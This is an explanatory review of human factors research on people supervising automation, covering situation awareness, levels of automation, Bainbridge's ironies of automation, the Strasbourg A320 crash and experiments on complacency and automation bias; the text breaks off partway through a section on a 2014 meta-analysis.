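# Control and responsibility when people supervise automation

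## What it means to supervise an automated system

One long-running branch of human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, concerns people who supervise automation. Automation is a machine or program that does work a person did or could do, such as an autopilot or an AI system that books travel for someone. Researchers in this branch ask what happens to a person's control over a process once a machine runs it, and whom others hold responsible when the machine fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the first problem in a much-cited 1983 paper.

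Motorway driving can be an ordinary case of supervising automation. The driver sets a cruising speed, switches on a system that steers and keeps its distance from the car in front, and then sits for an hour while the car holds its lane. The system may lose the lane markings at roadworks or fail to react to a lorry standing on the carriageway, so the driver still has to notice such failures and take the wheel.

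Engineers call it supervisory control when a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it, and intervenes if needed. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides this work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. On the motorway, a driver supervising an automated car chooses a route, enters a speed and a following distance, watches the road and the dashboard, works out why the car has begun to slow, takes the wheel, and remembers for next time that the system handles roadworks badly. Much of this work is mental, so a passenger cannot easily tell whether the driver is alert or distracted.

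SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the car industry's standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). A car that steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises is at Level 2, "partial driving automation". Choi explains in *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* that the driver remains in charge at Levels 0 to 2. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged.

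### In, on and out of the loop

The term "loop" probably comes from control engineering, where a controller senses the state of a system, compares it with a goal, acts, and senses the result. A 1972 patent for automated aircraft control described planes that a computer could direct while the human controller was "left out of the loop". The phrase spread before people agreed on its meaning. When a working group of researchers, carmakers and officials from Europe, North America and Japan tried to define it for driving, its members disagreed even about what the loop was.

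*The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) defines a driver's state by whether they physically control the vehicle and whether they monitor the driving situation. A driver who does both is in the loop. A driver who has handed over physical control but still monitors is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, whether or not they physically control the car, so the term also covers someone who daydreams while driving a car with no automation.

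To monitor in this sense, the driver must watch the situation, including what the automated system is doing, and understand how that situation is likely to develop. Merat and colleagues treat the three states as regions of a continuum. For example, a driver is partly in the loop when the car steers itself but passes forces back through the wheel. Driving also involves several loops. Drivers adjust steering and speed from one moment to the next, plan manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds or minutes, and choose routes over minutes or hours. A motorway system takes over most of the moment-to-moment control but leaves the route to the driver, who may follow it closely while paying no attention to the lane.

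Supervisors, whether in a cockpit, a control room or a car, are out of the loop when they no longer follow the process well enough to detect a failure or take over promptly.

### Situation awareness and how researchers measure it

Most researchers describe how well someone follows a process in terms of situation awareness, as the engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1995. It has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant facts, comprehension is understanding what they mean, and projection is foreseeing what comes next. The motorway driver perceives brake lights ahead, comprehends that the traffic has stopped and that the car is not slowing, and projects a collision within a few seconds. A driver can easily notice the brake lights without understanding what they mean or foreseeing the collision.

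The best-known test is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays, and asks questions that have right and wrong answers. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, T. Endsley and Clark, 2025) used a test of this kind. Its 31 participants spent 24 minutes on simulated flying tasks, in which they watched dials, answered radio calls, pumped fuel between tanks and took over steering whenever the autopilot failed. At unpredictable intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, the simulation stopped, the displays went blank, and 18 yes-or-no questions appeared, six for each level of awareness, drawn from a bank of 91.

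The fuel task shows how the levels differ:

- **Perception:** is a given pump switched on?
- **Comprehension:** is the fuel in a given tank rising or falling? The participant must know the state of every pump connected to the tank, and how the pumps combine.
- **Projection:** will the tank fall below its lower limit in the next 30 seconds?

Guessing would earn nine correct answers out of 18 on average, so the useful range of the score is narrower than it looks.

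Researchers cannot use this method on a real motorway because they cannot pause the traffic to ask questions. Smith and colleagues therefore tried to predict the scores from sensors that recorded brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. On data not used to build the models, the sensor readings accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in total scores but none of the variation in comprehension. The result is promising for a laboratory, but the sensors are not an adequate substitute for asking people questions. Eye-tracking alone has a more basic limit, because a camera can show where a driver looked but not how the driver interpreted what was there.

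Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier than testing it, but much less informative. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, identified 38 measurement tools and found the most extensive evidence of validity for the freeze technique, which pauses a task to ask people what is happening in it. Self-ratings mostly did not correlate with freeze scores and seemed to reflect people's confidence instead. A driver supervising automation may therefore feel well informed even after losing track of the road.

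The evidence for the freeze technique also has weaknesses. In a 2021 analysis that the review draws on, Mica Endsley counted how often the technique detected a difference in awareness that researchers had expected to find. It did so in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that followed the intended procedure. These rates are high, but they come from the technique's inventor and assume that the expected differences existed.

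Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that "situation awareness" is only a label for a variety of mental activities. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, still found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Because the association is only moderate, some supervisors could understand the problem and still act too late, while others could understand little and still perform well.

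### Levels, stages and the degree of automation

Watching a car that only holds its speed is a different job from watching one that also steers and changes lanes, so researchers need a way to describe how much a system does.

The most influential attempt to define supervision of an automated system is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remote-controlled vehicles and mechanical arms for underwater work. Human divers were reaching their depth limits, and nobody could yet build a robot that would handle varied undersea jobs alone, so a person and a computer had to divide the work. Around the same time, T. L. Brooks at MIT was developing a mechanical arm that an operator could teach to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, and then start with a single button. The operator could take the control handle at any point, but the handle and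 arm might by then be in different positions, and they had to be realigned before manual control could resume. This was an early and literal version of the problem of takeover, meaning a person's return to manual control.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Further up, the computer offers options, then recommends one, then carries one out if the person approves. Higher still, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, or acts first and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it decides and acts without consulting anyone. Sheridan later expressed some concern that people had taken the list more seriously than expected.

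The scale mainly describes who chooses an action and who can stop it, so it is less suited to machines that only gather or interpret information. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages of work that a machine can take over, each to a greater or lesser extent: information acquisition (collecting and filtering data), information analysis (combining the data into an assessment), action selection (choosing what to do), and action implementation (doing it).

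Suppose a hospital patient's blood pressure is falling. Automation could do a little or a lot of the work at any of the four stages.

| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | A monitor shows all readings and highlights the abnormal ones | The monitor shows only the readings it has classed as abnormal |
| Information analysis | A program lists several possible diagnoses | The program gives a single diagnosis |
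| Action selection | The program lists suitable drugs | The program chooses a drug and dose unless the doctor vetoes them |
| Action implementation | A pump delivers each dose when a nurse presses a button | The pump delivers and adjusts the drug by itself |

The stages are partly independent. A doctor may choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis, or diagnose unaided and let the program choose the drug. Endsley and David Kaber divided the work differently in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They separated monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it, and assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. Unlike the four-stage model, their scheme treats generating options as a separate step.

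Stages and levels together give a degree of automation, which ranks systems by how much they do for the person. Other things being equal, a system ranks higher if it works at a higher level within a stage, extends to a later stage, or both. One can write each hospital system as four numbers, one per stage, with 0 for manual work, 1 for the lower level and 2 for the higher. A system that highlights readings and lists possible diagnoses is then (1, 1, 0, 0). Replacing the list with a single diagnosis gives (1, 2, 0, 0), and keeping the list but adding drug suggestions gives (1, 1, 1, 0). Both changes increase the degree of automation.

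The rules do not determine which of the two upgraded systems is more automated, because one goes further in analysis and the other reaches a later stage. Comparing them would require a scale that measures a step up in level against a step to a later stage, and it is doubtful that anyone could construct one. Even when the rules do rank two systems, the ranking shows only which system does more, not how much more. Its value as a guide to human performance is also disputed, since Jamieson and Skraaning, among others, doubt that models of this type describe how operators behave in complex systems.

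### What "responsible" can mean

The terms introduced so far describe who does what. Responsibility is a separate matter, and the word has several senses that are easy to confuse. A recent Chinese case helps distinguish them.

The newspaper 经济日报 (Economic Daily), in *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* (2026), reports that more than 70 percent of new passenger cars in China now have Level 2 assistance, and describes two fatal crashes that ended in convictions. In one, in March 2025, a man stopped after a tyre burst and walked about 50 metres behind his car to set out a warning triangle. Another car, with its navigation assistance switched on, hit and killed him. According to the judgment, the Level 2 system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles on the road. The driver received an 11-month suspended prison sentence and paid more than 600,000 yuan in compensation on top of the insurance.

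Causal responsibility is how much a person's own decisions contributed to an outcome. The driver contributed by switching the system on and not braking, but the system's inability to detect stationary obstacles and the burst tyre also contributed. Causal responsibility is a matter of degree and is separate from fault.

Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position. The driver of a Level 2 car has a duty to watch the road, and still has that duty when looking away. SAE states that "role" refers to what a person is expected to do, given the system's design, so a driver who fails to monitor the road still has the role of driver while neglecting it.

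Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves criticism or credit, which usually depends on what the person knew and could have done. A driver who understood the system's limits and picked up a phone anyway seems more to blame than one who believed a misleading advertisement. Economic Daily accuses some carmakers of deliberately blurring the line between assisted and automated driving in their marketing.

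Legal responsibility is what a court or statute imposes, such as a prison sentence or a duty to pay compensation. It does not always match moral responsibility, since some laws make a person or company pay for harm without proof of fault.

Finally, blame is a reaction by other people. Researchers can measure it by describing an accident to volunteers and asking who was at fault, but the answers may not match anyone's causal responsibility or legal position. For example, an operator who must check every decision a machine makes, with two seconds for each, has full role responsibility but very little causal responsibility. Observers may still blame that operator first.

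## The theory of why supervisors lose control

An operator can have a duty to step in and still lack the means to do it well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why, mainly with examples from industrial plants such as power stations. Operators there had once adjusted the process by hand, and now mostly watched a computer adjust it. Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. She used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of what people expect, and people might expect automation to make the operator matter less.

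### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient, and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. Broadly, the operator has to check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it is not.

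Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced operators can raise a temperature smoothly to its target with a few well-judged adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct too far, and set the temperature swinging. Without practice, people get worse at judging the size and timing of each adjustment. A once-expert operator who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy corrections. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

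Diagnosing a fault depends on knowledge of how the plant behaves. This knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They build it by trying things and seeing the results, so they retain little from classroom teaching alone. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Researchers have since measured skill loss in pilots and doctors.

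A skilled operator still needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge pointed out that operators keep in mind not just readings but also predictions and decisions about the process, such as which tank will need attention next. This knowledge takes time to build, so manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who must respond to an alarm within a minute has to decide with very little information.

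Bainbridge argued that supervisors cannot follow the process all the time, drawing on Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance. These found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the process, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

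The last difficulty would remain even if operators never lost attention. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, faster and by more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since human judgement is a doubtful standard for checking a computer if the company installed it because that judgement was not good enough.

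Operators of automated plants therefore need more training than operators of manual ones. When alarms are frequent, operators practise controlling the plant and thinking about it as part of their normal work. If the automation almost never needs help, they have to get that practice through training, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also thought the job was a bad one because it was boring but carried great responsibility. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

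### What she proposed

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a process can go wrong and how cheaply it can be shut down. If shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is acceptable. Some failures, as in certain nuclear reactors, develop within seconds and need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can gain time by using responses they have rehearsed many times on a realistic simulator.

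She suggested that operators preserve their skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if manual control is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies for solving problems as well as fixed responses. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

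Other proposals concern the machine. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until compensation is no longer possible, so the system should also monitor for unusual changes and should fail in an obvious way. If a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even when faster methods exist. Bainbridge rejected adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system.

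Her argument combines several reasons why a supervisor might fail, and later researchers separated some of them. Three mechanisms need different remedies, so it helps to treat them separately.

### Attention moves away from a reliable system

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on both and attributed both problems largely to where people direct their attention. Before then, researchers had usually studied the two separately.

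An operator may have several tasks, one of them automated. The automated task has gone well so far, while the manual tasks will suffer at once if neglected, so the operator looks at the automation less. Usually nothing bad happens, which encourages the operator to look even less. When the automation does fail, the operator may not be looking, or may glance at the right display without taking it in. Automation bias can develop similarly. A doctor whose diagnostic program has usually been right may stop looking for symptoms that contradict it.

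Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Shifting attention to the tasks that need it is often sensible, so this account does not require the operator to be lazy. The word "complacency" is therefore awkward, because it implies that the operator should have looked more often. To justify the word, a researcher has to say how often a good supervisor would have looked, which is hard to work out for most real jobs.

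The attentional account predicts that people will miss more failures when they have other work to do and when the automation has been consistently reliable. If it is right, removing the other work should largely prevent these misses. If people with nothing else to do miss just as many failures, Mackworth's half-hour limit on vigilance explains the misses better than competition between tasks does. Laboratory experiments on complacency have tested these predictions by varying both workload and reliability.

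### Watching involves less thinking than doing

A supervisor can look at the right display and still understand less than someone who controls the process. To control a process, a person has to choose an action, predict its effect and compare the prediction with what happens. A supervisor can accept each reading without predicting or comparing anything. Researchers call this the difference between active and passive processing.

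Research on memory had suggested that people remember information better the more they think about its meaning, so Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they never had to think about it. Such a display would help them react quickly in normal conditions but might leave them with little understanding to use in abnormal ones. She also noted that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps for themselves.

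Some early evidence fits this theory. Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system manually than when they monitored an automated one. Strauch cites this result in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 review named after Bainbridge's paper. However, a person at the controls can also feel how the system responds to each movement, so the advantage may come from this extra information rather than from deeper thought.

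Handing over a task can also free a person to think about something else. In one study that Bainbridge describes, pilots reported planning in less depth with the autopilot on when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they reported more planning with the autopilot on. The effect on planning may depend on whether the person still has a problem to solve.

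If passive processing is a separate mechanism, supervisors should understand less than manual operators even when both look at the same displays for the same length of time. The gap should be larger for comprehension and projection than for perception, the other level of situation awareness. Giving supervisors real decisions to make should narrow the gap, even if the machine still carries those decisions out. An eye-tracker can help distinguish this mechanism from complacency, because complacency should often show up as fewer looks at the automated display.

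### Mode error and the Strasbourg crash

A mode error is taking an action that would be right in one mode of a system while the system is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is a harmless example. This kind of error can happen even when the person is alert and busy and the machine is working perfectly.

The standard illustration is the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg on the night of 20 January 1992. Pilots set the autopilot's descent by turning a knob until the right figures appeared in a small window. The figures 33 meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees in one mode and a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute in the other. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the captain had correctly worked out an angle of 3.3 degrees for the approach, which at normal approach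 speed is about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft began its descent at the right place but at four times the right rate, and hit a mountain just under a minute later, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

Nothing on the cockpit recording suggests that either pilot noticed the rate of descent. For roughly the last 40 seconds, the vertical speed display was amber, with its pointer at the end of the scale. The crew had changed their approach plan late in the flight, the final turn had been too tight, and both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The captain saw the airspeed rising and extended the airbrakes, but neither pilot tried to stop the descent. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system. Flight International reports that the airline had chosen not to fit one because it produced many false alarms. Such false alarms are a practical obstacle to Bainbridge's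 reliance on alarms.

The investigators could not establish with certainty why the descent was so steep. They drew a tree of every cause they could think of, then removed branches that the flight recordings, the wreckage or other evidence ruled out. Three explanations remained:

- **Wrong belief about the mode:** the captain thought he had selected the angle mode, but had forgotten to change modes or had pressed the wrong button. The Commission judged this "quite probable".
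- **Wrong number in a known mode:** the captain knew he was in the descent-rate mode but dialled in the number from his briefing out of habit. The Commission judged this "quite probable" as well.
- **Equipment fault:** a button failed, or the system corrupted a correct setting. The Commission judged this "not very probable".

Incident reports suggested that crews made a mode mistake of this kind and failed to notice it for some time about once in every 100,000 flying hours. The known fault that corrupted a setting had occurred about once in every million hours. Both figures are rough, and the Commission of Investigation warned that reporting systems tend to undercount problems.

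Some later accounts, such as Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, present the unnoticed wrong mode as a fact. *Airbus A320-111*, from the US aviation regulator (the FAA), describes it as a possibility. Both probable explanations are mode errors by the definition above, since 33 was the right entry for the other mode. But the captain had lost track of the mode only in the first, so a more prominent mode indicator might not have helped in the second.

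Clearer numbers could help in both cases, and the Commission of Investigation recommended that the panel show each setting unambiguously in its own units. Mode error explains how the descent began, but the crew's failure to notice it for almost a minute looks more like a problem of attention.

If mode error is a separate mechanism, it should affect busy, alert operators as well as bored ones, and it should occur mostly with controls where the same input has different effects in different modes. Redesigning those controls should reduce it even if reliability and workload stay the same. The A320's interface has since changed, but a fair comparison of the old and new interfaces would have to include the mistakes that crews caught at once, because the Commission noted that mode errors were fairly common in training and that crews usually corrected them quickly.

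### Testing the argument

Bainbridge wrote about plants that seldom failed, where many operators had previously done the job by hand. Many supervisors today have never done so, and some automated systems fail every day. Only some steps in her argument depend on the original conditions.

| Step in the argument | Does it require rare failures? | Does it require a former manual operator? |
|---|---|---|
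| The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not automate | No | No |
| Manual and diagnostic skills fade | Yes, since frequent takeovers provide practice | Yes, since a newcomer has no skill to lose |
| Knowledge of the current state takes time to build | No | No |
| People are poor at watching for rare events | Yes | No |
| The operator cannot check a computer that decides better than people do | No | No |

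People who never did the work manually never developed the skill, which strengthens the case for training. The theory's steps about skill and vigilance are weaker when the automation fails often, but only for the kinds of failure that are frequent. For example, a driver who corrects the steering ten times a day gets little practice at avoiding a stationary lorry.

How much the step about current knowledge matters depends mainly on the time available to respond. The problem is serious for a car that needs a response in two seconds and much less so for a chemical process that can wait an hour. The "impossible task" depends on whether a person can recognise a bad result without following the reasoning behind it. An operator can see that a tank is about to overflow without understanding the control program, but a wrong diagnosis may look just like a right one.

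Barry Strauch, a former US accident investigator, compared Bainbridge's claims with later accidents. His closest match involved a cruise ship whose captain and deputy entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic steering system. When the ship began to wander, they raised the limit on its turns to silence the alarms, then left the bridge. The second mate, who did not know about the settings, took manual control and made the ship swing more and more widely until it leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Bainbridge had predicted that an operator who took over in this way might set the process swinging and be unable to tell a fault from a misjudged correction.

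Strauch also describes three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which pilots failed to monitor the airspeed because they believed the automation was controlling it. In the 2013 crash at San Francisco, the pilots manually reduced thrust, and the system responded by changing to a mode that no longer controlled airspeed. This was not a malfunction, but neither the pilots nor their instructors knew it could happen. Inattention and poor knowledge of modes can therefore combine in one accident.

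Bainbridge's remedies have a mixed record. After an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, alarms went off almost immediately, but controllers misread their cause for more than 17 hours and restarted the pumps twice. Their supervisors did no better. Regular manual practice has often not been properly tried, since companies have little reason to pay for more training than regulators require. The airline in the San Francisco crash discouraged even occasional manual flying.

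Strauch concludes that the ironies remain unresolved. His cases show that the failures Bainbridge described happen, but he chose them because they were accidents, so they cannot show how often supervisors take over successfully. He also acknowledges that accidents have become rarer. Around 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year, while in 2017 its most recent fatal airliner crash was the San Francisco crash of 2013. He credits better procedures, training and equipment, including automatic warnings of high ground. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, because automation can make the whole system safer while making it harder for people to intervene when they must.

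### Is human variability a defect?

In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) make the more basic criticism that the field has misdescribed the operator. They argue that researchers have compared people with machines since the 1950s and treated human variability as a fault, so training, procedures, design and automation become ways to make people behave more predictably. They think this is a mistake because work as people do it always differs from work as designers imagine it, and systems function only because people adapt to the difference.

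Their example comes from an operating theatre with a new patient monitor. Before each operation, staff had to plug in cables, label the channels, reset the sensors and rearrange the display so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the equipment never produced it without this work. An observer who checked only whether staff used the monitor as its designers intended might have missed the effort that made it usable.

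Hollnagel and Dekker also say that Bainbridge did not explicitly address the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Otherwise their criticism applies less to her than to the field. She too objected to designers who saw operators as unreliable, and she ended by saying that people are impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Still, most of her argument concerns what operators lose or cannot do, so researchers who test it will tend to measure missed alarms and slow takeovers and are less likely to count the problems that operators prevent.

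The Strasbourg flight shows why variability is hard to classify as an asset or a defect. The airline's procedure told pilots to select the angle mode before the final turn. The Commission of Investigation thought the captain might have postponed this because the other mode made it easier to follow the controller's headings. If so, he made the kind of practical adjustment that Hollnagel and Dekker value, and it helped cause the crash. Other pilots may have done the same on many flights and landed safely, but an accident investigation would not have recorded those flights.

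## Laboratory experiments on supervising automation

In a laboratory, experimenters can present many people with the same fault, vary how much a machine did for them beforehand, and count how many notice. They can then conclude with some confidence that automation caused the misses, which is seldom possible from an accident report. However, the participants are usually students at desktop computers rather than pilots in aircraft.

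### Losing an expert system

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether people who have relied on a machine do worse when it stops working. Their participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses specialists' knowledge to recommend decisions. Some participants kept more control over the decisions than others. The expert system then failed, and Endsley and Kiris measured how long participants took to decide without it.

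Low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions after the expert system failed. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

Navigation was the only task in the experiment, which supports this reading. If supervisors lost track of a process only because other work distracted them, the experiment should have found little loss of awareness. Participants may still have let their minds wander. The link between awareness and decision speed is also a correlation, since participants were not assigned to have high or low awareness, and slower decisions are not necessarily worse.

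### Missing the failures of a steady machine

Most supervisors have other work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people did three tasks in a simulated flight. In the main condition, participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while a program monitored the gauges and corrected the faults it detected. Participants also had to catch the faults it missed.

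*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments. The 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, each completed four half-hour sessions. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. When the program caught one, a red light came on and the program fixed the fault within four seconds. When the program missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press the right key.

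For some participants, the program caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between these two rates. Both arrangements average about 72 percent, so participants whose program varied did not have more misses to find overall.

They found far more of the faults, though. Their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the rate for people with the steady program stayed low. The difference was statistically significant from the second block on. The experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with the steady program then improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the others. The two groups had detected faults about equally well during manual practice, so a difference in ability does not explain the result.

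When Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task, people detected the program's failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was constant or variable. The attentional account of complacency predicts this result, but the result is weaker evidence against Mackworth's half-hour limit on vigilance, because gauge faults occurred more than once a minute, and an operator watching a real plant may wait weeks for one.

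Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes a model of where people look that helps to explain the pattern. The chance that someone looks at a display depends on four things:

P(look) = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much the display stands out, and effort is the work of moving one's eyes to it. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that something will happen there, and value is the importance of the task the display serves. When a program has behaved the same way for half an hour, expectancy probably falls, so people look at its gauges less even though the gauges are just as important. A program that keeps changing would keep expectancy from falling.

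The model does not easily explain another of the 1992 results. People whose steady program missed 7 of 16 faults did not detect significantly more of its misses than people whose steady program missed only 2. This is surprising because people would be expected to watch a program more closely if it missed nearly half the faults. Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed attitude that people form when they first meet a device and that hardens when the device keeps behaving the same way. On this view, how closely people watch a program depends more on its consistency than on its quality. But the experiment spread 24 people over four reliability schedules, so it could have detected only a very large difference between the schedules, and the result may be due to the small sample.

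Another doubt is that the instructions might explain some of the misses. The experimenters told participants to supervise the automation, but also to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated. A participant who neglected the gauges was therefore partly doing as asked, and it is debatable whether "complacency" is a fair word for misses that arose this way. The instructions cannot explain the gap between the groups, since everyone had the same ones.

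The time spent under automation may also matter. In another experiment in the same report, 18 young adults handed one of three tasks to a computer for ten minutes and then took it back. They did this four times, while six others never used automation. Participants reported only a quarter to a half of the small irregularities that the experimenters had put into the automated task, so they had not followed it closely. Yet they did not perform significantly worse after taking the task back than before. This result fits Bainbridge's advice about short spells of manual control, although it comes from groups of six people and from tasks they had practised minutes earlier.

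### Silence and bad advice from a decision aid

In these experiments the machine either did the job or failed to do it. Many systems instead give advice and leave the action to a person, which adds a second kind of error. Researchers divide automation bias into omission errors, in which people miss problems the machine did not flag, and commission errors, in which they follow its wrong advice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the standard experiment on both in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the design. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that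 announced events and how to respond to them. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Anyone who checked the gauges and the map could have got all 100 right.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
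|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The "about 6" follows from subtracting the other figures from the total.)

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), citing the published paper, reports that students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent. Students with the aid followed about 65 percent of the wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

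The bottom row of the table shows that students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events where the aid failed. Per event, the aid added about 0.13 correct responses when it worked and took away about 0.52 when it failed. If people behaved the same way at every failure rate, the aid would stop being worthwhile once it failed on about 20 percent of events, the value of f at which 0.13 × (1 − f) = 0.52 × f. That is 80 percent reliability. Wickens cites a similar threshold, about 75 percent, for programs that warn air traffic controllers of possible conflicts.

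This calculation treats every error as equally serious. If errors made when the aid fails are ten times as serious as ordinary errors, as they might be if the aid tends to fail in unusual and dangerous situations, the aid stops being worthwhile at a failure rate of about 2.4 percent. The experiment shows that people using the aid make more of one kind of error and fewer of another, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the job.

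The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. The aid was right 94 percent of the time when it gave instructions, and they guessed 82 percent. They also did not clearly use the time it saved for something else. If the aid had freed their attention for the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly. They also found the experiment just as difficult as the other students did. These results do not fit well with the theory that attention simply moves from the automated task to the manual ones.

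Skitka had the students fill in a questionnaire after the flights. Those who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map had made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of .44 for omissions and .66 for commissions. A feeling of shared responsibility may have made them less careful. Since they answered afterwards, students who had relied on the aid may also have been describing what they had done rather than why they had done it.

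Designers often propose adding a second person to make up for the first one's carelessness. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped to monitor and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Pairs did not make significantly fewer omission or commission errors than students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did telling students beforehand that they must verify.

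Teaching students about the two types of error helped a little. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, while a silent aid gives no sign that anything needs checking.

### The routine-failure trade-off

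Experiments that compare an aid with no aid don't show how performance changes as a machine does more of the work. Many researchers expected that more automation would improve performance when the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. They call this the routine-failure trade-off, or the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

By the early 2010s a number of experiments had compared two or more degrees of automation, with mixed results. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 of them. The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers used rank orders. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and again by how well people performed. Two conditions tied on performance if the difference between them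 was not statistically significant.

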